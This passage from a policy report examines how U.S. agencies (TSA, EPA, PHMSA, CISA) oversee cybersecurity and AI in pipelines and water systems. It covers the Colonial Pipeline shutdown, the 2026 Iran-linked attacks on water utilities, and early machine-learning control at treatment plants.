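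The agencies differ widely in legal authority and inspection, and those differences are well documented. There is much less evidence on skilled staff and money, although arguments about regulators' expertise are largely about these. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many people at FERC, the NRC, the TSA and the EPA could judge a test of a control model. In 2021, CISA proposed building a tool to estimate what each lead agency's work should cost, which might have produced comparable figures. GAO found that CISA still had no timetable for the tool a year later. A congressional committee could get rough figures much faster by writing to the four agencies.

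Raw headcounts of AI specialists would be misleading because the sectors differ so much in size. If the NRC and the EPA had ten specialists each, the NRC would have fewer than 10 reactors per specialist, while the EPA would have about 17,000 drinking water and wastewater systems per specialist.

### Good plans and safe plants

GAO mostly judges documents in its reviews. When the EPA published its risk assessment and plan, GAO closed two recommendations, although the plan's measures of success were broad and contained no numbers. That was fair, since the EPA had done what GAO asked. But publishing the plan did not itself make any pumps safer, and an agency with few staff could get the same result with well-written documents.

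To go further, the auditors would need to compare what happens in plants under different regulators, but the data don't exist. National rules on reporting cyberattacks were still unfinished in May 2026, and Hinchman acknowledged that the full scope of attacks on water systems was unknown. Faults in AI control systems are even harder to count, because an operator who corrects a bad setting may treat it as routine and not report it. The auditors visited three systems for the water review, enough to learn how such systems work but not to measure how safe they are.

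Nearly all of these reviews also concern cybersecurity. Even GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity*, published in November 2026, is about AI as a means of attack and defense. Some of the findings apply better than others to AI that runs equipment. An agency that can't make a plant assess its computer security will probably struggle to make it assess a dosing model, unless another law helps. But a security expert who can spot an exposed controller may not know how to test whether a model responds correctly to muddy water, so a regulator that is strong on cybersecurity could still be weak on AI.

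The 2024 assessments are still the only ones to cover AI in every sector, and they describe what agencies knew in January 2024. AI systems can now carry out long tasks with little supervision, which few people planning for a water plant would have considered then.

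## What changed in pipeline oversight after Colonial Pipeline

Pipelines offer nearly a before-and-after test of whether a stronger regulator changes what operators do. Until 2021, the TSA relied on voluntary guidelines for pipeline security. Within three weeks of the criminal attack on Colonial Pipeline that May, the TSA issued a binding order, and more followed.

### Voluntary reviews by a handful of people

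The TSA has been responsible for pipeline security since Congress created the agency in 2001. A 2007 law required it to issue pipeline security rules if it considered them appropriate, but it published guidelines instead and visited companies that agreed. The table combines GAO's count of the TSA's pipeline security staff with a figure the TSA administrator gave the Senate two months after the attack.

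| Period | Pipeline security staff |
|---|---|
| 2010–2011 | 13 |
| 2012–2013 | 14 |
| 2014 | 1 |
| 2015–2018 | 6 |
| July 2021 | 39 |

In fiscal year 2014, the TSA did not complete a single review of a pipeline company's security policies. That figure slightly exaggerates the collapse in oversight, because a reorganization had moved security reviews to employees who covered every kind of surface transportation. But in *Impacts of Emergency Authority Cybersecurity Regulations on the Transportation Sector* (Gorman and Lorincz, 2024), the written testimony for a House hearing, Kimberly Denbow of the American Gas Association said that the TSA had replaced pipeline experts with generalists.

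The guidelines also let each company decide which of its sites were critical. Operators of at least 34 of the 100 most important pipeline systems said they had no critical sites. The TSA chose sites to visit from the companies' lists, so it had none to choose from for those 34 systems. Agency officials told GAO that these companies had enough backup capacity to do without any single site, which may well have been true of some.

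Six of the ten pipeline operators and three of the five industry associations that GAO interviewed thought a lack of cybersecurity knowledge might keep the TSA's staff and contractors from fully assessing a company's defenses. The TSA had also gone five years without tracking whether companies followed its recommendations. The record of pipeline security before 2021 is therefore poor, which makes it hard to compare with later years.

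The industry still preferred this arrangement to binding rules. Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO report calls for reforms in TSA’s pipeline security program* (2018) quotes an industry statement that the guidelines gave companies the flexibility to keep up with new threats.

### The shutdown

On April 29, 2021, attackers logged in to Colonial's network through an old remote-access account that the company thought was unused. They had the password, and the account required no second proof of identity. Just before 5 a.m. on May 7, an employee found a ransom note on an office computer. A criminal group called DarkSide had copied company data and locked some of the office systems.

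Colonial then decided to shut down the pipeline, and within little more than an hour all 5,500 miles were idle. The company did not know how far the attackers had got and feared they might reach the computers that run the pumps and valves. Press reports at the time said it was also worried about billing its customers. Investigators later found no sign that the attackers had reached the control equipment, and AI played no part in the attack.

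Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million in bitcoin the next day, and the Justice Department recovered roughly half of it in June. The company restarted the pipeline on May 12, but deliveries took several more days to return to normal. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the shutdown as a week long.

The pipeline normally carries about 45 percent of the fuel used on the East Coast. Prices rose, drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and thousands of gas stations ran out of fuel.

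### Orders within three weeks

The TSA could respond without a new law because the 2001 statute lets its administrator issue security directives immediately, without prior public comment. A board of officials from seven departments and offices then reviews each directive, and any it does not ratify expires within 90 days. The EPA had no comparable power in 2023, when it tried and failed to require cybersecurity checks at water systems.

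The May directive required pipeline companies to report cyberattacks to CISA within 12 hours, according to the Federal Register's *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021). The TSA later extended the deadline to 24 hours. Companies also had to name a coordinator whom officials could reach at any hour, compare their practices with the guidelines, and plan how to fix any gaps.

A second directive, in July, went much further. It required companies to adopt specific protections, write a plan for keeping the pipeline running during an attack, and have their network design reviewed every year. GAO (2021) called the directives important because the voluntary guidelines had left out key protections.

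Seven trade associations, whose members include most of the country's pipeline operators, strongly objected to the July directive in an August letter to the TSA (AFPM, AGA, AOPL, API, APGA, INGAA and GPA Midstream, 2021). They warned that companies might have to choose between obeying the directive and running their pipelines safely. They also complained that the TSA had not answered their technical questions, even though the deadlines were close, and had not shared the intelligence that made the directive urgent. A company could propose a different way to protect its systems, but it did not know how the TSA would judge the proposal or how long that would take.

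The letter does not describe any accident or outage that the directive had caused, and the associations had an interest in looser rules. The TSA had also sent them drafts of the directives, taken written comments and held conference calls, according to slides published by PHMSA (2021).

Still, the complaint makes technical sense. Suppose a rule gives every company 30 days to install a security patch. An office can restart a few computers overnight, but restarting a pipeline controller might stop a pump, so engineers may prefer to wait for planned maintenance and protect the controller another way until then. A regulator with more pipeline engineers would probably have seen this problem before issuing the order.

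### From fixed measures to results

The TSA came to agree that its initial approach had been "too prescriptive" and had made it harder for companies to respond to new threats, as two senior TSA officials, Gorman and Lorincz, told the House subcommittee. After technical meetings with the companies, TSA (2022) announced a revised directive in July 2022 that focused on results.

Under the revised directive, each company lists the computer systems critical to its pipeline, then writes a plan to keep its office and control networks separate, limit who can use them and watch for intruders. Once the TSA approves the plan, the company must carry it out. TSA's *Revision of Agency Information Collection Activity under OMB Review* (2026) adds that companies must test their attack response plan at least once a year, submit a yearly plan for checking their defenses, and keep records that inspectors can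 see.

Separating the office and control networks addresses what went wrong at Colonial. If the company had been sure that an infection on its office computers could not spread to the control room, it might have kept the pipeline running.

The requirement would also affect some uses of AI. If a vendor's model in an off-site data center recommended pipeline pressures, the company would have to send data out of its control network and bring the recommendations back in. Its plan would presumably have to explain how it protected that connection. But the directive, like the two water bills, deals with intruders and not with a model's mistakes.

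The industry got the flexibility it wanted, but this made the TSA inspectors' job harder. They could easily have checked whether a company met a 30-day deadline, whereas judging a company's own network design takes expertise that operators in 2018 doubted the TSA had.

### Did the companies comply?

The TSA did not at first make sure that all pipeline companies followed its 2021 directives on time, according to a September 2023 audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG, 2023). The audit concluded that the directives should strengthen pipelines' defenses if companies followed them. The news site HSToday reported that the agency had no formal system for tracking compliance. The TSA had also failed to follow up on companies' assessments of how well their security worked, much as it had failed to follow up on its own recommendations before 2018.

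The later figures are much better. By November 2024, according to Gorman and Lorincz, the TSA had approved every pipeline company's security plan and 99 percent of the plans for checking that the defenses worked. It had finished its initial inspections that May, 22 months after the rewrite. Before 2021, a company could decline a visit. Colonial had put off one of the TSA's voluntary reviews during the pandemic, and lawmakers pressed its chief executive about the delay in June 2021.

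The TSA's January 2026 notice estimates that about 100 companies will spend 80,231 hours a year on the plans and records the directives require and on the voluntary reviews, which continue for physical security. That is roughly 800 hours per company, or two days a week for one employee.

The directives changed companies' written plans and probably what they do in their control rooms, but it is less clear whether they made pipelines safer. The figures come from the TSA itself, and its officials did not say in their written testimony how many plans the agency sent back or what its inspectors found. A 100 percent approval rate could mean that every company did good work, that the TSA made weak companies revise their plans, or that the agency was easy to satisfy.

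The TSA was also slow to fix some of its own problems. ITPro's *TSA failed to meet pipeline cybersecurity recommendations, says US government watchdog* reports that four of GAO's six cybersecurity recommendations from 2018 were still open six years later. By then, according to SC Media's *GAO finds gaps in TSA’s cybersecurity efforts*, the TSA had finished its workforce plans but had not added cyberattacks to its 2010 plan for recovering from pipeline incidents, even though a cyberattack had shut down the country's largest fuel pipeline more than three years earlier.

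### A permanent rule, still unfinished

Security directives are meant for emergencies, and the TSA has to keep renewing them. *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025), a summary by the industrial security company Dragos, describes a version that took effect in May 2025. In a January 2026 notice, the TSA still treated the requirements as mandatory.

Denbow objected that this is a poor way to regulate gas utilities, which plan their spending years ahead. Each new version can add requirements, and companies have little official say in them. Her association's board had endorsed "reasonable cybersecurity regulations" in 2021, so by then at least part of the industry was arguing more about the form of the rules than about whether to have any.

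A permanent rule would answer some of these objections. The TSA had planned to publish one by September 2024, according to the news site MeriTalk, but only got as far as proposing it that November. The proposed rule would cover about 293 organizations, including 115 pipeline operators as well as railroads, transit agencies and bus companies. It would make the security plans a permanent requirement and add a yearly evaluation of each pipeline company's cybersecurity.

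The TSA issued its first binding order less than three weeks after the Colonial Pipeline attack. Five years later, in June 2026, the Congressional Research Service reported that the TSA's permanent rule was still not final and that the president's order to reduce regulation could delay it further.

### Running a pipeline by hand

Pipelines also have a safety regulator, PHMSA, which proposed in May 2022 to fine Colonial $986,400. According to Luczak's *PHMSA Issues $1MM Proposed Civil Penalty to Colonial Pipeline*, the agency alleged that the company had not prepared properly to shut down and restart the pipeline by hand, and that this had added to the national impact of the attack. Colonial was entitled to contest the allegation, which does not by itself prove that better preparation would have shortened the shutdown.

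PHMSA based the case on a 2020 inspection of Colonial's control room procedures, before the attack. Its rules require fuel pipeline operators to test every year how their employees would communicate while running the line by hand. Normally, a few people in a control room start pumps and open valves hundreds of miles away. Without the control system, crews have to go to the pump stations, read the gauges, and agree by phone on the order of operations. If one crew starts a pump while a valve farther along is still closed, the pressure can rise dangerously. During the shutdown, Colonial temporarily ran one line between North Carolina and Maryland by hand.

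The law firm Vinson & Elkins objected to the case in *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually*. It questions whether it is safe to push a company into manual operation when the company would rather study the situation first, and suggests that PHMSA may have been using a safety rule to protect the fuel supply. The safety concern is serious because a stopped pipeline is usually safer than one that tired crews are running by phone. But practicing manual operation gives a company a choice between running and stopping that it might not otherwise have.

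Any operator that relies on automation can end up where Colonial was on May 7, suspecting a problem, unable to tell how far it extends, and forced to either trust the system or operate without it. Determining the extent of the problem could take even longer with an AI control system. If a model recommends one abnormal pressure, the cause might be an attacker, a broken sensor or the model itself, and engineers may need days to work out which of its other recommendations were also bad.

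A company that added a learned model to an existing control system could fall back on the fixed settings its PLCs used before, instead of operating valves by hand, if it kept those settings and still employed people who understood them. If attackers might have changed the PLCs too, the company would need crews to work the valves and communicate by phone.

PHMSA's rule on manual operation, like the disinfectant rule for drinking water, applies no matter what caused the failure. When AI makes mistakes without being attacked, this older safety rule may be more useful than everything the TSA has issued since 2021.

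### How much one case can prove

The TSA had the power to issue binding pipeline security rules for two decades before the Colonial attack but did not use it, even though the case is often cited as proof that a crisis can give a weak agency power. The attack changed the politics, and companies that had defended voluntary guidelines in 2018 were soon negotiating the details of binding rules.

The TSA took longer to build expertise. It credited a 2018 law, passed well before the attack, with letting it expand its pipeline staff to 39 people, though that total includes policy and field staff and is not strictly comparable with GAO's earlier counts. Even with the larger staff, the agency wrote a directive it had to replace after a year, and it needed almost two more years to complete its initial inspections.

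The companies might have improved their security without the directives. Pipeline executives had seen Colonial's chief executive testify before Congress, and insurers were asking harder questions about ransomware. The smaller pipeline companies that the directives do not cover would make a poor comparison group, because the TSA chose the most important companies, and those probably attract more attackers and have more money for security.

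A few years without another attack on this scale would also be only weak evidence that the directives worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the directives halved the risk, from an average of one such attack every ten years to one every twenty. The chance of five years with no such attack would be about 61 percent without the directives and 78 percent with them.

The TSA also had only about 100 companies to inspect. At the same pace, it would need more than 170 years to visit the roughly 9,400 water systems that each serve more than 3,300 people.

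The TSA acted quickly because millions of drivers noticed the shutdown, but a machine-learning model that slowly wore out a pipeline's pumps would not attract that kind of attention.

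## Water systems: limited federal authority and the attacks of 2026

After the Colonial shutdown, the Biden administration used existing laws to impose security requirements on pipelines and then on railroads. In March 2023 it tried to do the same for drinking water, but the EPA had no law that clearly allowed it, and the agency gave up that October. In late July 2026, attackers disrupted water systems in at least seven states.

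Some experts blame that defeat for part of the damage, but the attackers reached large cities with federal security duties as well as villages with none. Federal agencies have warned that AI is making such attacks easier, though these attackers mostly used weaknesses that are older than today's AI. No public evidence suggests that AI was running any of the plants they reached.

### What the law asks of a water system

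In 2002 Congress required community water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their weaknesses, write an emergency plan and send the assessment to the EPA. A 2018 law added natural hazards to the assessments and ended the requirement to submit them. A utility now certifies to the EPA that it has done the work, and reviews it every five years. The EPA therefore sees less of what utilities find than it did two decades ago.

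The assessment must cover "electronic, computer, or other automated systems", including their security, and an AI control system seems to qualify. But the law focuses on natural hazards and malevolent acts, so a utility could comply fully without checking how often its model is wrong.

The law also sets no security standard and does not require any regulator to read the assessments. Compliance is voluntary for smaller drinking water systems, and wastewater plants have no equivalent duty.

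EPA relies on persuasion. It says it directly eliminated 350 vulnerabilities in 2025 and is doing everything "within its authority" to help.

### The memorandum of March 2023

In late 2022 Microsoft detected an intrusion into a water system in Guam, and American intelligence agencies traced the intrusion to China. Officials worried about the military bases there and about poorly protected civilian systems elsewhere, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026).

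The EPA's answer was to use existing inspections. State inspectors visit each community water system about every three years for a "sanitary survey" of its wells, pumps, treatment and daily operation. The memorandum told states to examine the cybersecurity of operational technology as well. If an inspector found a serious weakness, the utility would have to fix it. Surveys cover small systems too, so the memorandum would have extended some oversight to the towns that the law on assessments leaves out.

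Arkansas, Iowa and Missouri sued, and AWWA and other industry representatives also went to court. The EPA argued that its rules already required inspectors to review a system's equipment and operation, and that a computer controlling a pump was part of both. The challengers replied that this was a new requirement presented as an existing one. If so, the EPA should have asked for public comment first, and it may have needed a new law. The states also objected to the cost for small towns.

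A federal appeals court suspended the memorandum that summer, and the EPA withdrew it in October. The court never decided whether the agency's reading of the law was right, so it is still uncertain whether the EPA has the authority it claimed. Senator Schiff's Water Cyber Shield Act would grant that authority explicitly.

Kevin Morley of AWWA told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the 2023 approach was "one-size-fits-all" and that the EPA had not really involved the industry. He now says the sector needs minimum requirements.

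One of the utilities attacked in July 2026 was in western Arkansas. Gus Serino, a control systems consultant who used to work for the Massachusetts water authority, thinks the memorandum would have removed most of the easy targets, though not all of the risk. The timing is consistent with his view, since a three-year inspection cycle that began in March 2023 would have reached nearly every community system before the attacks. But many of the inspectors were trained to assess wells and filters, and states would still have had to make each town follow up. Serino's claim is plausible for factory passwords, which an inspector can ask about, but less so for connections that a contractor installed and the operator has forgotten.

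### Violations and weaknesses

The existing law has not worked well even where it applies. The EPA reported in 2024 that more than 70 percent of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating the law's basic requirements for assessments and emergency plans. The EPA may have chosen to inspect systems it already suspected, so the figure is not a reliable estimate for the whole country. A violation can also be a missing document at a plant whose computers are secure.

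The EPA's inspector general, an internal watchdog, checked 1,062 drinking water systems serving at least 50,000 people each and found critical or high-risk security weaknesses in 97. Those 97 were only 9 percent of the systems, but they served about 26.6 million people, an average of about 274,000 each. They were city systems with a legal duty to assess their own security, and many could have afforded a specialist.

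The faults were often basic. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity of the Municipal Water Sector* (2025) mentions utilities that had never changed default passwords, used one login for the whole staff or left former employees with access. The EPA took at least 100 enforcement actions under the assessment law between 2020 and 2024, or about one for every 96 of the almost 9,600 systems subject to the law at the time.

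Nobody has published comparable figures for the smallest systems, so it is impossible to tell whether even this weak duty helps. The inspector general also found problems with how utilities report attacks, so regulators may never learn of some of them.

### Oldsmar, Aliquippa and Muleshoe

The best-known reported cyberattack on an American water system may not have been an attack. In February 2021 an operator in Oldsmar, Florida, reported that someone had taken over his screen and raised the setting for lye, which reduces the water's acidity, to more than 100 times its normal level. He immediately reversed the change. Officials announced a cyberattack, and policy documents still often repeat the story. But in 2023 the former city manager said an employee had probably made the change by mistake, and the FBI said it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion.

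Although the Oldsmar incident involved a single changed setting, a witness and a federal investigation, the public still does not know for certain whether a hacker or an employee was responsible.

On November 25, 2023, intruders shut down a pump on a line carrying drinking water from the treatment plant in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, according to Sophos' *Iranian Cyber Av3ngers Compromise Unitronics Systems*. They also left anti-Israel messages on equipment with Israeli-made components. The group responsible, CyberAv3ngers, has links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The group probably targeted Aliquippa because of the equipment it had bought, since the campaign was global and CISA later counted at least 75 compromised devices.

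In January 2024, intruders made a water tank overflow in Muleshoe, Texas, until staff switched to manual control. A group that presented itself as pro-Russian activists claimed responsibility.

Oldsmar, Aliquippa and Muleshoe all have more than 3,300 residents, so federal law required all three utilities to assess their risks. None of the incidents is known to have involved AI.

### The attacks of July 2026

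The next campaign began while the United States was at war with Iran. On April 7, 2026, the FBI, CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the EPA warned that hackers linked to Iran were breaking into industrial controllers. EPA (2026) said that the intrusions had already disrupted equipment at some drinking water and wastewater systems. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of Iran-Linked Cyber Hacks on Water, Energy Systems* (2026) reported that the targets also included the energy sector and government facilities.

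Virginia's drinking water regulator passed on the federal agencies' simple precautions in the Virginia Department of Health's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026), which recommends that utilities limit controllers' exposure to the internet and replace default passwords. The regulator had no power to require these steps. The federal agencies updated their warning on July 22, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*.

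Four days later, pumps and controllers began to fail in Minnesota. The operator in Braham, a city of about 1,700, found on a Monday morning that the treatment plant's pump had stopped. The city asked residents to save water and drew on a storage tank for the couple of hours workers needed to take manual control of the pump. Maple Plain declared a brief state of emergency. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) describes similar trouble in New Jersey, Michigan and Georgia over the same few days.

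On July 30 CISA urged utilities to take exposed controllers off the internet immediately. MeriTalk reports that attackers had locked some operators out of their own equipment and that some utilities had to run their plants by hand for a sustained period.

The worst attack was in Georgia, where attackers shut down a pump station and the water pressure fell. This appears to be the attack in Clayton County, outside Atlanta, where officials told residents to boil their water. When pressure drops, dirty water from the surrounding soil can enter the pipes through leaks. Musheno (2026) graded the severity of the attacks for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*. The Georgia attack was rated "medium" and every other attack "low" or "medium-low", according to Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water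 Infrastructure* (2026).

The hackers did not manage to contaminate anyone's drinking water. In CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, Nikita Shah gives much of the credit to staff in Minnesota and elsewhere, who quickly switched to manual controls and backup supplies. That response depended on staff knowing how to run the equipment without its controller, a skill a town could lose once an AI system ran its plant.

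Analysts disagree about whether the attackers could have done more. According to Small Wars Journal, Iran may have been holding back and sending a message, or the attacks may have been close to the best it could do. Shah leans toward seeing the attacks as opportunistic, because they used basic methods against very weak defenses. If the attackers were holding back, the next attack could be worse than July's mild results suggest.

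Shah also reports that some of the attackers' access dated from January 2025. They could have been inside those systems for 18 months before people noticed in July because the pumps stopped. American officials have warned for years about Volt Typhoon, a quieter group that they link to China and that tries to stay hidden inside American infrastructure until a conflict. Neither a small plant's operator nor the EPA is likely to notice such an intruder there.

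### Counting the victims

Published counts of the July attacks range from seven states to twelve and from 55 attacks to more than 100 systems.

| Who counted | When | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | About the end of July | At least 7 states | States with attacks that the FBI had confirmed |
| CBS News | August 6 | At least 12 states | Information from unnamed sources |
| Musheno | August 18 | 55 attacks in 9 states | Press reports and analysis by CSIS |
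| CSIS (Shah) | August | At least 12 states and 100 municipalities | Basis unclear |
| CISA | Late August | More than 100 systems | Internet-exposed systems that attackers targeted in July |

The state counts are fairly easy to reconcile. The FBI's figure was an early minimum, and Musheno relied largely on press reports. The sources for CBS News's *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* seem to have known of cases that no town had announced, so twelve is probably the best minimum.

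CISA said it had seen malicious activity "targeting over 100 internet-exposed systems", most often controllers connected directly to a cellular modem. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) treats each system as a separate utility, but one utility can have several exposed systems. An attacker can also target a system without disrupting it. Musheno's figure of 55 and CISA's of over 100 could therefore both be right.

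Even if CISA's figure means 100 separate utilities, the campaign, though wide, affected only about one in 660 of the country's community water systems and public wastewater plants.

Minnesota had 36 of the 55 attacks Musheno counted. Small Wars Journal suggests a political motive, because the state was prominent in this year's elections and President Trump often criticizes its Democratic government. But many Minnesota towns may have hired the same contractor or bought the same modem, or the state may have been better than others at finding and announcing attacks.

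No federal agency published a national count until late August. Before then, the public relied on reporters and a think tank.

### Who was responsible

The evidence points to Iran, but the American government does not appear to have formally blamed it for the July attacks. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported on August 10 that intelligence agencies were confident that the Revolutionary Guard was behind the attacks but were still debating which part of it. Trump had said publicly that he did not think Iran was responsible, and had blamed Minnesota's governor. One person familiar with the matter thought officials might be reluctant to contradict him.

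Two days later McLaughlin wrote that no known Iranian group had taken credit. Shah's commentary says CyberAv3ngers did claim responsibility, so the claim may have come later. Such claims are weak evidence because Iranian groups often exaggerate what they have done. Around the start of September, CPO Magazine's *CISA* still described the attribution as unofficial.

On November 30 the security company Palo Alto Networks published a report on a new CyberAv3ngers campaign against water and energy companies in the United States and Britain. *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) identifies CyberAv3ngers as the group behind the earlier attacks on American water utilities. According to Palo Alto Networks, the group used to deface the computers that staff use to monitor a plant, but now sabotages computers used for safety.

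That change matters more than the number of victims. A plant's safety equipment is supposed to stop a dangerous process when the normal controls fail. It would also be the last protection against a bad setting from an AI control system, but not if an attacker had already disabled it.

### Attack scripts written by AI

On August 19, 2026, the NSA, CISA, the FBI, the Energy Department and the EPA issued a joint warning about controllers made by Siemens. NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) reports that hackers were using AI to write attack scripts from public information about the devices. The agencies say, without giving a figure, that this is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to build tools that work against industrial equipment.

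The agencies think the hackers were probably studying targets and testing methods so they could cause disruption later. The advisory does not name a country or connect the scripts to the pumps that stopped in July. It is good evidence that AI is helping people prepare attacks on American plants, but it does not show that AI caused any of the summer's outages.

Such help would be useful to an attacker moving from one manufacturer's equipment to another's. The April warning had named controllers from Rockwell Automation. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin (2026), for *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, that hackers used to have to get hold of a device or read its manuals before they could attack it. A model that has learned from the manuals can shorten that work by answering a hacker's questions.

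The weaknesses have not changed. Experts told Sabin that AI mostly helps hackers exploit existing faults. In July, the faults were controllers exposed to the internet, often with default passwords or none. CyberAv3ngers had broken into Aliquippa in much the same way in 2023, before AI was much help with such work.

AI probably helps attackers most where defenses are weakest. As an invented example, suppose a hacker needs 200 hours to learn how a controller works, then one more hour to get into a controller exposed to the internet, or another 200 to get into a well-defended one. If AI cuts the learning to 10 hours, the total time falls from 201 hours to 11 for the exposed controller, or about 95 percent, and from 400 hours to 210 for the defended one, or about 48 percent. A stronger model would also shorten the work of getting through good defenses. But a small waterworks with an exposed controller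 had little protection except that few people knew how to attack it, and AI removes that protection.

By the same reasoning, AI matters less to groups that already know the equipment, such as the Iranian hackers who have studied American controllers for years. The larger change may be that AI lets less skilled people carry out attacks too. GAO's November 2026 assessment of AI and cybersecurity describes an attacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services in February to launch a widespread attack. The attacker reportedly got into several devices using stolen login details. The devices had weak passwords and required no second proof of identity, so long-established precautions would probably have stopped the attack.

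GAO concludes that AI has magnified the reach and impact of traditional attacks, and it describes an emerging trend of AI agents carrying out several stages of an attack with little human help. Its conclusions come from published work, interviews and a meeting of experts, so they rest more on informed judgment than on measurement. Several of the experts also named fragmented regulation and poor data sharing as key challenges for cybersecurity in general, and the water sector has both problems.

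Defenders are also getting AI. McLaughlin reports that the people behind the volunteer project Franklin are working with Vanderbilt University, with Pentagon funding, to train AI agents that would defend water plants' control equipment in real time. Such an agent would have to act quickly and might be able to stop a pump. GAO's policy options include human approval for any consequential action that a defensive AI system starts, and a fallback, such as manual procedures, for when the system fails. Both would be difficult overnight at a plant with one operator.

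### Did weak oversight make the difference?

If a lack of federal duties had determined which water systems were hit in July, most of the victims would be systems serving 3,300 people or fewer. Four Minnesota cities disclosed attacks, according to Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities*. The table also includes Clayton County and lists each larger utility's deadline for renewing its certification to the EPA.

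| Place | Residents, roughly | Federal duty to assess risks | Certification due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clayton County, Georgia | 300,000 | Yes | March 2025 |
| Plymouth, Minnesota | 81,000 | Yes | December 2025 |
| South St. Paul, Minnesota | 21,000 | Yes | June 2026 |
| Braham, Minnesota | 1,700 | No | None |
| Maple Plain, Minnesota | 1,700 | No | None |

Three of the five utilities had federal duties, and the largest seems to have suffered the most serious attack. South St. Paul's certification was due less than four weeks before the attack. The attackers got into all three of the larger utilities, even though each had reviewed the security of its automated systems within the previous 16 months, assuming it met its deadline.

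Five places are a poor sample, though. More than 30 communities in Minnesota had trouble, and most have not been named publicly. Many may be small, since reporters are more likely to cover a big suburb than a village. The table does show that requiring water systems to assess their own risks, with nobody checking the result, provides little protection. We can't judge from it how a binding standard with inspections would have done, because no water system in the table was subject to a federal one.

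Indiana, Maryland and New York have recently required water systems to assess their cybersecurity risks, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that authorities knew of no related attacks in any of them. This is weak evidence that the laws helped, because most states had no known attacks. If the attackers had hit 12 of the 50 states at random, they would have had about a 43 percent chance of missing all three. California also had no known attacks, and a spokesperson for its emergency services office warned against taking reassurance from that.

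The same hackers also attacked better-regulated sectors, which makes it harder to blame the attacks on water systems on weak regulation alone. Shah reports that Iranian attacks since February have also affected controllers in energy infrastructure, fuel tanks at gas stations and the Los Angeles metro. Rob Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, told McLaughlin that he knew of victims outside the water sector in the July wave too. The August advisory lists chemicals, food and manufacturing among the main targets of the AI-written scripts.

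The Telegraph reported that hackers backed by Iran broke into a British power plant at around the time of the American water attacks, causing a four-day shutdown but not affecting the country's wider power supply. Mueller has medium confidence that the same group was responsible for both. He told Sabin that the type of plant and the devices involved were still unknown, so it is hard to say what security rules applied there.

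The energy sector's tighter overall regulation therefore didn't keep the attackers out. But the sector is broad, and NERC's standards and the TSA's pipeline directives don't cover a gas station's fuel tank. The public accounts mention no disruption at an American reactor, high-voltage control room or TSA-regulated pipeline.

That record is weak evidence that reactors and pipelines are better defended than water systems. The country has about 66,000 community water systems and public wastewater plants, fewer than 100 reactors, and about 100 pipeline companies under the TSA's directives. If attackers had picked 100 victims at random from all of these, they would most likely have missed every reactor and all of those pipeline companies, even if these were no better defended than a village water system. The attackers may also have preferred water systems because attacks on them frighten people.

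The 110 days between the April warning and the first attacks in Minnesota are the best evidence that voluntary oversight failed. The agencies had described the threat and recommended cheap precautions, yet more than 100 systems were still exposed to attack in July. Chris Harris, who heads the Arkansas Rural Water Association, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that after the attacks his group urged members to disconnect exposed controllers, but he was unsure how many had done so. He said many people in small towns can't see why Iran would be interested in them. Nobody seems to have counted how many utilities acted on the April warning.

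A binding rule would have given those utilities a reason to act, but a utility can also protect itself without one. Cedar Rapids, Iowa, which supplies about 135,000 people, was largely protected because its control system is not connected to the internet. Its utilities director has refused to connect it since the attacks of September 11, 2001, although several people advised him to. No federal agency required him to keep it offline, and Iowa was one of the three states that sued the EPA.

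The August advisory warns that owners who depend on outside contractors may not realize that their controllers are exposed. Such a utility could certify in good faith that it had assessed its risks while one of its pumps was still reachable from the internet. A regulator could find that pump without sending an inspector, by scanning from outside as the attackers did. But the scan would not show whether a learned model inside the plant was choosing a safe dose.

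## How AI that runs physical equipment fails, and who would find out

A learned model can set an unsafe chlorine dose even without an attack. Skeptics of new AI rules argue that plants have always had faulty sensors and badly tuned controllers, and that existing rules would catch AI mistakes too. Whether they are right depends on what operators let the AI control and who checks the result.

### How much control operators have given to AI

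Most documented uses of AI in water and power are for forecasting or advice. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations*, published in 2023, surveyed a random sample of 49 large American water utilities. Twelve, or 24 percent, had used some form of AI, mostly in experiments, partial models or tools that staff ran by hand. Because the sample was small, the true share of large utilities could have been from about 15 to 38 percent.

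WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026), a newer survey of 100 water professionals, found that 2 percent of utilities used AI at scale, a figure that probably rests on two people's answers. The survey was about looking after pipes and pumps, so it doesn't show whether AI was running any of them.

Wastewater plants have gone further. Carollo Engineers (2026) reports that its research team put the air supply at a Los Angeles County plant in Pomona under machine-learning control and cut the blowers' energy use by 57 percent. The company is now leading a project to have a model control disinfectant dosing at a full-scale plant. The Water Research Foundation's *Implementing Machine Learning Process Controls at Water Resource Recovery Facilities* describes another, federally funded project that demonstrated data-driven control at full-scale wastewater plants.

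Drinking water plants can buy such systems too. In June 2026 RLCore announced software that keeps learning while it adjusts a plant's settings, and advertised savings of 15 to 25 percent on chemicals and energy (Water Online's *RLCore Unveils RLTune*). But a product launch is not evidence of use, and there seems to be no well-documented public case of a learned model setting the chlorine dose at an American drinking water plant without a person approving each change.

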